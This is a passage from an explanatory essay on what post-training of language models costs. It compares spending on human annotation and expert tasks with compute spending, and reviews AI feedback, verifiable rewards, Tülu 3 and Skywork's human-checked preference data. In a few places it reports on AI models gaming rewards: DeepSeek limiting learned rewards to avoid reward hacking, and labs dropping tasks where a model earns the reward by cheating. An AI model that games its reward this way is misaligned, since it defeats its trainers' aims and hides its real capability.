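| Llama 2 | mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million comparisons, fine-tuning, RLHF, safety work |
| Llama 3.1 | mid-2024 | over $50 million | a similar amount of preference data, larger models, a team of about 200 |

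These are an informed outsider's guesses, but the figure for Llama 2 can be checked against Lambert's own price for a comparison. At $5 each, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $7 million, which is consistent with his estimate. At $20 each, they would have cost $28 million, more than his estimate for the whole project. Meta therefore probably paid closer to $5 than to $20, as a very large customer might. Hugging Face's half-million-dollar purchase in 2023 suggests a similar price. It included demonstrations as well as about 80,000 comparisons, so the comparisons cost at most about $6 each.

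Lambert estimates that Llama 3.1 cost much more to post-train than Llama 2, but believes the two models used about the same amount of preference data, so the increase should not be read as a rise in the price of human data. The estimates are based mainly on data costs and the number of staff. If each of the 200 people on the Llama 3.1 team cost Meta $300,000 a year and spent six months on the model, their pay would account for $30 million. Lambert also estimates that Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, cost over $1 million to post-train, although its developers bought no human data. Post-training can be expensive even without annotators, because it requires staff and the computing power to generate and check machine-made examples.

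### Whether data cost more than computing in 2024

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang make the best-known argument that human data has become the larger expense. They compared the combined estimated 2024 revenue of major data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total computing cost of training six leading models from that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The vendors' revenue was 3.1 times the computing cost, and Zhu and Kang concluded that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trends continued.

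The comparison depends heavily on what counts as computing. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they included only the final training run for each model. Before that run, a lab trains many smaller models to test ideas, and some large runs fail. The vendors' revenue includes all the data that labs bought for pilots, threw away in the first weeks or never managed to use, as happened to Hugging Face. The estimate therefore includes the cost of trial and error for data but not for computing.

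A rough calculation shows the size of this omission. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), and Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for Scale AI. Dividing the total of about $2.1 billion by 3.1 gives a little under $700 million for all six training runs. In the same year, OpenAI alone spent $7.81 billion on research and development, according to the audited accounts described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Part of that went to salaries, but if even a third went to computing power, OpenAI's research computing cost more than Surge and Scale AI together received from all their customers.

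Counting only the final run would make sense for estimating the cost of training the same model again. In that case, the lab would have to pay for the computing again, but the data would add no cost because the lab would already own it.

Vendors' revenue also includes work unrelated to those six models. None of the six is a Google model, yet Dataconomy lists Google among the key customers that Scale AI later lost. Kourabi and Patel think Surge also sells to Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai. On the other hand, Zhu and Kang's total leaves out annotators whom labs employed directly, which lowers their estimate. The revenue figures are uncertain too. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, over 60% above the figure that Zhu and Kang quote. With that number, the ratio would be closer to 4 than to 3.1. The estimate could therefore be too low as a comparison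 of vendor revenue with the cost of final training runs, and still be a poor guide to what labs spend overall.

Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They acknowledge that the first figure comes largely from Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, and that such growth won't last. The market as a whole can't have grown 88-fold. If spending of about $2.1 billion in 2024 were 88 times the 2023 level, these vendors together would have earned about $24 million in 2023, not much more than Lambert's upper estimate for Llama 2 alone. Averaging growth rates can produce a number like this. If one vendor grows from $1 million to $100 million and another from $500 million to $1 billion, their average growth factor is 51, but their customers' total spending has only a little more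 than doubled.

Finally, Zhu and Kang give two case studies in which they assume a price of about $100 for each training example.

| Model | Computing cost | Examples | Data cost at $100 each | Data cost relative to computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 | $14 million | 28 times |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $60,000 | 167 times |

They point out that the data would still cost more than the computing if their price were ten times too high. That is correct, and $100 is on the low side for a task that an expert writes from scratch. But the case studies show what the data would have cost if people had made all of it to order, not what anyone paid. MiniMax didn't publish its data costs. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained a later model, V3.2, on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At $100 each, these tasks would cost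 about $2.5 million, but the code already existed and software can do most of the extraction. The computing costs in the table are also small because they cover only the last stage of training. SkyRL-SQL's $360 budget could not have paid for pre-training, so its developers must have started from a model that someone else had trained at far greater expense.

Zhu and Kang do establish the narrower point that, once a capable model exists, training it further on a few hundred or a few thousand tasks can take so little computing power that paying experts to write the tasks is by far the larger cost. This would apply to a hospital adapting an open model to its own pharmacy, but not to a lab that trains frontier models.

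### What labs spent in 2025 and 2026

A fairer comparison is between one lab's spending on data and its total spending on research computing in the same year. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, which implies about $9.5 billion in 2025. On these numbers, human data and environments cost about a tenth as much as research computing.

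These numbers are plans and projections, and other reported figures differ. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes internal forecasts that put the cost of acquiring training data at only $500 million for one year, and less after that. ForkLog's figures rise to $8 billion by 2030. The forecasts may date from different times, and "training data" could mean licensed news articles as easily as expert annotation. But even the higher figure for 2025 is far below the cost of computing.

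Anthropic's spending shows the same pattern. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Its computing costs became public in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models, and another $2.4 billion on serving its customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower figure in its title for the same six months, though both figures come from the same filing. By either figure, Anthropic spent $1 billion on computing about every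 three weeks.

EconoTimes' summary of the expenses in a lab's prospectus has no separate figure for human data, and payments to data vendors would normally be counted under research and development, along with salaries and chips. The vendors' own accounts are therefore the best remaining guide to what labs pay.

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to 茄子. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which was about $410 million over the six months, or $2.3 million a day. Kim gives a figure of over $1.5 million a day for October 2025, so paid expert work was growing quickly.

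Human data still cost much less than computing. Mercor's revenue from all its customers was about a fifteenth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing in the same six months. Mercor is only one vendor, but if the whole market were five times its size, all labs together would have spent about $3 billion on human data, roughly a third of Anthropic's spending on computing.

Growth in computing costs has not slowed either, although Zhu and Kang thought it might. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, so it almost quadrupled in a year. Mercor's annualised revenue, its latest month multiplied by twelve, reached $2 billion in June 2026, and the company expected $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Because Mercor was growing, the June figure is higher than its actual revenue for the half-year, which was equivalent to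 about $1.2 billion a year.

Only part of what labs pay vendors goes to experts. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If an expert's pay stayed at $85 an hour and Mercor reached those margins only by raising prices, an hour would cost labs $157 in 2027 and $193 in 2030. Mercor expects its margin to improve because it is growing and changing what it sells, so prices need not rise that much. Foody writes that Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries for its employees, who don't include the contractors who do the annotation. Some of the "human data" budget therefore pays for computing too.

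### The text nobody paid for

These figures leave out the largest body of human work in a language model, the text it learns from in pre-training. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write that text from scratch for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at the deliberately low wages they assumed, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

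If a writer earns $10 an hour and produces 1,000 words in that time, each word costs one cent. At that rate, a trillion words would cost $10 billion, and developers now train models on many trillions of words.

Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that AI companies owe something to the people who wrote the text. The estimate is much higher than what a lab would have to spend, because people wrote nearly all of this material for other reasons, and licensing it costs far less than commissioning it again. But it helps explain why computing power takes up so much of the budget. Labs got most of their human data without paying the people who wrote it, and they pay by the hour only when they need something nobody has written down, such as a pharmacist's reasons for putting a prescription on hold.

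### Why an expensive task can be worth buying

If data is a small part of the total cost, labs could afford to pay more for each item, and Mechanize has argued that they should. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* by estimating how much computing power a model uses on a single task.

They take the price of computing from what xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model, which was $15 per million tokens of output. A lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output at about this price. In Mechanize's experience, an attempt at a difficult task already produced about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Epoch AI had found that attempts were getting five times longer each year, so the three founders assumed 500,000 tokens a year later. They also assumed that the model makes 64 attempts at each task, a number they attribute to the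 training of DeepSeek R1. One training run then costs

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480 \text{ per task}$$

Labs use a task again in experiments and in training later models. With five uses, the total comes to $2,400.

Each assumption changes the result in proportion, and some of them are generous.

| Assumptions | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Attempts | Uses | Computing cost per task |
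|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's estimate for August 2025 | 100,000 | $15 | 64 | 5 | $480 |
| Mechanize's forecast for a year later | 500,000 | $15 | 64 | 5 | $2,400 |
| Forecast with computing at half the price | 500,000 | $7.50 | 64 | 5 | $1,200 |
| Forecast with 16 attempts | 500,000 | $15 | 16 | 5 | $600 |
| Forecast with a single use | 500,000 | $15 | 64 | 1 | $480 |

The price per token is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, according to Kahn, so the price customers pay can be more than twice what the computing costs. Erdil and colleagues are right to use the customer price if the lab would otherwise have sold that capacity. If the lab had already set the chips aside for research, the cost of the computing is more realistic. The number of attempts is easier to defend, because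 a lab that makes only a handful of attempts can't learn much from tasks that a model rarely solves.

The next step in the argument is that data and computing power need each other. A lab that spends $2,400 on running a task wastes most of that money if the task is badly made. Suppose it can buy rough prescription tasks for $100 each or carefully reviewed ones for $1,000. With computing included, a rough task costs $2,500 and a careful one $3,400. The careful task costs ten times as much to buy but only 36% more to use, so it is the better purchase if the model learns at least 36% more from it. In general, if $P_1$ is the price of the rough task, $P_2$ the price of the careful one and $C$ the computing cost of each, the careful task has to teach

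$$\frac{P_2 + C}{P_1 + C}$$

times as much as the rough one.

| Computing cost per task | Total cost with a $100 task | Total cost with a $1,000 task | How much the better task has to teach, relative to the cheaper one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $150 | $1,050 | 7.0 times as much |
| $480 | $580 | $1,480 | 2.6 times as much |
| $2,400 | $2,500 | $3,400 | 1.4 times as much |

When computing was cheap, a lab did better to buy seven rough tasks than one good one, unless the good one was exceptional. Long attempts at a task use more computing, which makes the quality of tasks matter more than the quantity. This also gives labs a reason to pay for the slow reviews that expert tasks need, since a grader that rewards the wrong behaviour wastes the computing and makes the model worse.

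However, a lab can discover that a task is bad before spending the full $2,400. It can run a few attempts first and drop the task if the model always succeeds, always fails or earns the reward by cheating. If that check costs $50, a bad task wastes $50 plus its price. Cheap tasks then remain attractive as long as their faults are easy to find, as they are when a task is impossible. It is much harder to find the fault in a prescription task that rewards a plausible but outdated dose.

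Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain's interviews, published a few months later, found prices of $200 to $2,000, so prices had not reached the predicted level by early 2026, though the highest were close. The interviews aren't fully independent support for the theory behind the prediction, because Barber and Denain quote Mechanize's $2,400 to put their own prices in perspective. Mechanize also sells the carefully made tasks that the argument recommends. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but some of its inputs come from the company, including the figure of 100,000 tokens on which the forecast rests.

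Even if a task costs about as much to buy as to run, data comes to only a tenth of OpenAI's computing bill because labs use most of their research computing on other things, such as pre-training, experiments and tasks they didn't buy. Kourabi and Patel believe that Google used less than 5% as much computing on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pre-training it, and that the figure was about 5% for the Chinese developer of the Qwen models. Lambert thought post-training could take up 40% or more of all the computing for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. As labs devote a larger share of their computing to post-training, their spending on tasks should grow faster than their spending on chips, provided that people still have to write the tasks.

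## How far AI feedback and automatic checks replace annotators

Labs would have less reason to buy comparisons and tasks from people if models could produce them, especially since a model's comparison costs far less than a person's. Much of post-training now uses such substitutes, but each relies on people at some point.

### Feedback from a model

Anthropic first used AI feedback to replace one kind of human label, judgements about harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. They gave harmful requests, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, to a model that RLHF had made helpful but not safe. They then asked the model to criticise its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. They repeated this several times with different principles, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the final versions.

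The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a language model picked the one that better fit a principle. These choices replaced the crowdworkers' harm labels in training the reward model. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

People still did a lot of the work. Crowdworkers had written harmful requests in earlier projects, and the reward model learned what was helpful from human comparisons. Crowdworkers also judged the finished models, and they preferred the new one to models trained on human labels for harm. Part of its advantage came from a change of instructions. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, whereas the new evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Models trained on the older labels had therefore learned to be evasive, which Anthropic no longer wanted. With written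 principles, a lab can edit a principle and have a model relabel the data, instead of waiting weeks for new annotations.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI feedback improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the model giving the feedback was the same one that training started from. This is possible because choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, for models as well as for people.

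They also tried leaving out the reward model and having a language model score each new answer during training, which worked better than their standard method. This also avoids relying on comparisons that go out of date, because the judging model always scores the current model's answers. However, the lab has to run the judging model on every answer.

Most careful readers can judge a summary or an ordinary conversation, so these results don't show that a model can replace a pharmacist as an annotator. Even on simpler questions, a model's labels can depend on the task's wording. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better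 than those trained on human labels, but only when GPT-5.2 judged separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. When a single question combined the two, it labelled 30% of comments hostile instead of 22%.

The researchers split the question because human annotators had agreed poorly on the combined version in a pilot. They could tell that the split also helped GPT-5.2 because several people had labelled each of 1,200 test comments. GPT-5.2's labels replaced human labels for training, but people still designed the questions and labelled the test comments.

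### Answers that a program can check

Where a program can check the answer, training needs no judge at all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way, starting from a pre-trained model and using no demonstrations. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked them. The training algorithm then scored each attempt relative to the others:

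$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for using the correct format.)

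R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total, and no person had to judge any of them. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. DeepSeek left out examples of human reasoning because it thought that imitating people might stop the model from finding better methods. Training still needed questions with reliable answers or tests, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming.

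R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, because the reward didn't depend on clarity. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores. DeepSeek later trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). These included the best of the model's own attempts and examples of other tasks.

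No program could check whether an answer to a general question was helpful, so DeepSeek used AI feedback. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek could train against checkable answers for thousands of steps, but it used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

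Demonstrations can help even in mathematics. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* that fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning gave the best results. The number of solutions mattered most for how good the model could eventually become, and harder ones increased the benefit. But people don't have to write the solutions, and for R1, DeepSeek generated many of them with the model itself.

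A program can check part of a model's answer to a pharmacy question. If a child weighs 20 kg and the dose is 15 mg per kilogram, the program can check that the model answered 300 mg. But it can't check whether the model explained the dose clearly or noticed that the parent had already given some.

### Rubrics scored by a model

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to answers like these, which no program can verify, as Lambert explains. They also save labour, because they spread a few hours of an expert's time over many attempts. If a rubric takes $h$ hours at an hourly rate $w$, and the lab uses it to score $n$ attempts at a machine cost of $c$ each, the cost per attempt is

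$$\frac{h w}{n} + c$$

Suppose that a rubric takes two hours at $116 an hour, and that checking one attempt against it costs 2 cents.

| Attempts scored | Expert time per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | $232.02 |
| 64 | 1.9 minutes | $3.65 |
| 320 | 23 seconds | $0.75 |

The last row assumes five training runs with 64 attempts each. If the pharmacist instead spent five minutes judging each of the 320 attempts, the work would take almost 27 hours and cost about $3,100.

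A gap in the rubric affects all 320 scores, so the pharmacist has to read some high-scoring answers and add missing criteria. Reading ten answers after each of the five runs, at five minutes per answer, takes more than four hours, twice as long as writing the rubric. Writing the rubric and reading these answers together still take less than a quarter of the time needed to judge every attempt.

The savings also stop once the model meets every criterion. The pharmacist then has to write a harder question, unless a model can do that too.

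### Generated tasks and self-play

A reliable way to generate a task is to start from the answer. For example, a program could create an exercise in reviewing prescriptions by taking a file of nine safe prescriptions and adding ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin. Because the program added the unsafe prescription, it can record which one the model should put on hold. Pharmacists would have to supply the list of dangerous combinations, but the program could generate thousands of files from one list.

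Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used a similar method to teach a model to follow precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They wrote 33 examples by hand, covering 25 types of instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used these examples, with descriptions of imaginary people for variety, to write almost 30,000 instructions with answers, about 900 for each human example. Removing this data and similar sets for mathematics and programming lowered the model's score for following instructions from 72.8 to 53.6.

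Researchers have since begun generating whole environments. Banerjee and colleagues cite projects from 2025 that create tasks from existing codebases or have AI agents write software projects with tests. They also cite one from 2026 that generates simulated tools backed by databases. These methods suit software because a program can run the result. A generated hospital simulation might also run without errors, but only someone who has worked in a hospital would notice if its doctors never corrected a prescription by phone.

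In self-play, a model writes problems for itself to solve. One copy might earn a reward for writing problems that another copy solves only some of the time, so the problems get harder as the solver improves. A program has to check the solutions, because otherwise the copies can reinforce each other's mistakes. For example, if both copies have learned an outdated drug dose, one will put it in the answer key and the other will earn a reward for repeating it.

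These methods replace human labour partly with computing. In *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) rate synthetic data and self-improving systems as needing little existing data, but give them the highest ratings for the computing they require and their reliance on capable models. Generating tasks therefore helps most when a lab has spare computing power and its models already have most of the relevant knowledge.

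### Tülu 3, a recipe without paid annotators

The Tülu 3 project combined several of these substitutes. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, trained the models from Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 without buying any human data. For each prompt, four models wrote answers, and GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer the rejected one, which produced 354,192 pairs for DPO. A final stage used verifiable rewards for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

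| Model with 70 billion parameters | Average score on Ai2's tests |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 72.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 76.2 |
| Final Tülu 3 | 76.2 |
| Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct | 74.1 |

Meta had trained its version from the same pre-trained model, with large amounts of human preference data and a far larger budget. Ai2 chose the tests and used them to decide which data to include, so the comparison favours Tülu 3. Even so, AI feedback was good enough to compete with an expensive human dataset on the skills these tests measured.

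Lambert and colleagues used a program to check more than 66,000 generated pairs labeled by AI, and found that the preferred answer followed its instructions exactly in only about 26,000. Removing the failures brought little benefit, since adding the remaining pairs improved the score for following instructions by only one point and slightly lowered the average. A model can apparently learn something from the better of two answers even when that answer is wrong.

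The researchers also took prompts from existing preference datasets, including the human-labelled HelpSteer2, and generated new answers and labels for them. Models trained on the new versions did better. But the new answers came from newer models, so the gain doesn't show that GPT-4o judged better than people.

Tülu 3 used plenty of human work that others had already paid for or given away. Its training data included 9,500 demonstrations from No Robots, a dataset Hugging Face had bought from Surge, and conversations written by volunteers. It also included 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Removing WildChat lowered the smaller model's average score after fine-tuning from 60.1 to 58.9. Adding new prompts also helped more than adding new responses to existing prompts. A dataset with 383,000 pairs did no better than one with 64,000 when both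 used the same prompts.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 public datasets. A preference dataset from one of Ai2's OLMo 2 models, released in 2025, ranked first. Reward models trained on it averaged 69.4 points, compared with 68.2 for the human-labelled HelpSteer3.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback using the same budget for each. Most comparisons instead use the same number of examples for each, which leaves out the main advantage of AI feedback, its lower price.

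They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write helpful answers and to summarise. They fine-tuned each model and then ran DPO on one dataset. The human preference data came from public datasets. For the synthetic data, a small Tülu 3 model wrote the conversations and answers. They then used the larger Qwen-3-32B to judge each pair of answers 32 times and took the majority verdict.

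The researchers estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation, nearly all of it for judging. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought either 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The researchers tested budgets from $100 to $1,000, plus a $13,000 budget for human data only, enough for 10,000 pairs. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers to 2,048 prompts.

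At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the models stopped improving or got worse. Olmo's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000, and more of its answers ended mid-sentence.

Human data improved the models much more slowly. At $13,000, the best human dataset for helpfulness overtook synthetic data for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. In summarisation it never caught up, and small amounts even made Qwen worse than it had been without any training:

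| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate in summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The formula for noisy labels helps explain both the fast start and the plateau. If mistakes are random, a comparison that is right with probability $q$ provides information in proportion to $(2q-1)^2$. A label from a person who is right 75% of the time provides 0.25 units, and one from a model that is right 65% of the time provides 0.09. But about 130 synthetic labels cost as much as one human label, and together they provide 11.7 units, or 47 times as much information. This advantage disappears on questions that the judge consistently gets wrong. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the plateau reflects the limits of using one small model to write all the answers and one model to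 judge them.

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help. The researchers tried spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data. At 95%, the remaining $650 still bought almost seven synthetic pairs for every human pair in the helpfulness data. Nearly all the mixtures did worse on average than the better source alone. In summarisation, for example, Llama won 52% to 56% of comparisons after training on mixtures, 59% after training on human data alone, and 72% after training on synthetic data alone.

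Some human data was also bad. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Votes also depend on a comment's humour and visibility, and a forum comment is a poor example of how an assistant should answer.

The findings may not apply to frontier labs. The trained models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights. The human datasets were already public, and some dated from 2020 to 2022. The evaluation relied on an AI judge, which agreed with each of the two researchers on 66% to 78% of comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other. The judge may share some preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic data.

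The study's main limitation is that few credentialed experts took part, and the tests asked for general helpfulness and summaries of Reddit posts. A pharmacist's comparison would cost far more than $1.30, but on a hard question about warfarin, it might contain knowledge that no number of one-cent AI labels could supply. The study is strong evidence against paying people for ordinary chat comparisons, but it doesn't test expert ones.

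### A small core of human labels

A lab can also use human labels to improve machine labels instead of mixing the two. Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI did this with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Models had written the prompts, the answers or both in more than 99% of the pairs.

First, annotators carefully checked a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models, for example to run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers then trained a reward model, tested it on these pairs and looked for similar ones in the unchecked pool, concentrating on cases where it was wrong or unsure. If the reward model gave probability $p$ to the answer that people preferred, the number of similar pairs they fetched was

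$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \leq 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A mistake therefore added eight new pairs, a narrow success at $p = 0.6$ added four, and a confident success at $p = 0.95$ added only one. Language models then labelled each new pair, using as examples up to eight similar pairs that people had already judged. In pharmacy, for example, a model judging an answer about warfarin and aspirin could use pharmacists' judgements about warfarin and ibuprofen.

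After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. They processed the remaining pairs without further human help. For example, they kept a pair if its existing label agreed with both a reward model trained only on human-checked data and at least one other automatic judge. They ended up with 26 million usable pairs.

Checking the pairs mattered far more than the number of pairs. In a test on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced almost no gain. But training on 290,000 checked pairs was enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

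In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. The gain from human work also depended on how the annotators did it:

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also machine-written notes on what a good answer should contain | 1.1 points |
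| Also search engines, language models and detailed rules | 3.2 points |

People working without help were only slightly better than machines working alone. The best labels came from people who used machines to check facts and then made the decision themselves.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, did this over about nine months. They completed 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, which is about one for every 200 to 350 pairs in the final dataset. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, though the researchers who helped weren't paid extra.

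These results don't necessarily contradict Tülu 3's success with AI labels alone, because Ai2 generated new answers from strong models, while Liu and colleagues filtered old pairs that models had mostly written and often already labelled. A second AI label on such a pair adds little unless human examples guide it. Fully automatic labelling may also work better now than in 2025, since Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the newest reasoning models on the whole dataset.

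The annotators were rarely specialists. The researchers found that when annotators couldn't tell which answer was right, language models with search tools were the only practical alternative to paying for experts. A lab applying the same method to hospital prescriptions would need pharmacists for its human-checked core, but perhaps a few dozen instead of thousands.

### Where people are still needed

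Annotators are hardest to replace where an answer can't be checked and experts can't fully explain what makes it good. In Liu and colleagues' data, language models working alone agreed with the human-checked labels on 75% of pairs that had a fairly objective answer, but on only 63% of subjective ones. When the models were given human examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. The models could evidently apply standards they couldn't work out alone, as long as someone had already judged a similar case.

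For new skills, there are often no similar cases for a model to draw on. If a hospital changes how it approves prescriptions, a model trained on the old procedure can't reliably write tasks for the new one or judge attempts at it. A stronger model might help, as GPT-4o helped Tülu 3, but a lab whose own models are the strongest has no stronger model to use. Someone who knows the procedure has to produce the first examples, although models can then write variations on them.

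People also have to decide what a model should value by choosing the principles it applies. Bai and colleagues admit that their choice of principles for Constitutional AI was fairly ad hoc, and argue that a wider group should help write future versions. Choosing principles takes few labels, but the people who choose them need what Coyne calls authority. Liu and colleagues warn that fixed guidelines, which make annotators more consistent, may also hide the preferences of minorities.

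Finally, someone has to check the AI judge. Suppose that a lab wants to know how often its judge is right about prescriptions, to within 3 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true figure is about 80%, the number of cases that pharmacists need to check is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.03^2} \approx 683$$

Having pharmacists check about 680 cases, at an hour per case and $116 an hour, costs roughly $79,000. The number of cases they need to check is the same whether the AI judge goes on to label ten thousand answers or ten million, so checking gets cheaper per label as the project grows. But the check gives only an average, which could hide a consistent mistake about one drug. The result also applies only to the kinds of cases the pharmacists checked, so a lab that moves from prescriptions to cancer treatment needs a new sample and probably different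 experts.

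## Whether AI progress depends on expert data

Expert data is a bottleneck only if models would improve noticeably faster with more expert work to train on. A lab can need experts without being held back by a shortage of them. For example, a lab that has to check its AI judge on 680 prescriptions needs pharmacists, but not necessarily many more than it already has.

### The argument that models learn too slowly

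Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers (not the Patel who wrote with Kourabi), made the best-known case that AI progress depends on expert data in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He observes that models need far more examples than people to learn the same thing. He doubts that labs have made much progress on this weakness, and thinks models have improved mainly because labs gave them more and better examples.

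His next premise is that reinforcement learning, which he describes as a way of producing data, works only if some of the model's attempts at a task succeed. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^{64}$$

A model that gets a prescription task right 1% of the time has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in a batch of attempts. If its success rate is 0.01%, that chance falls to 0.6%, and the lab wastes nearly all of its computing power. Patel concludes that experts have to demonstrate each skill first, so that the model has something to build on.

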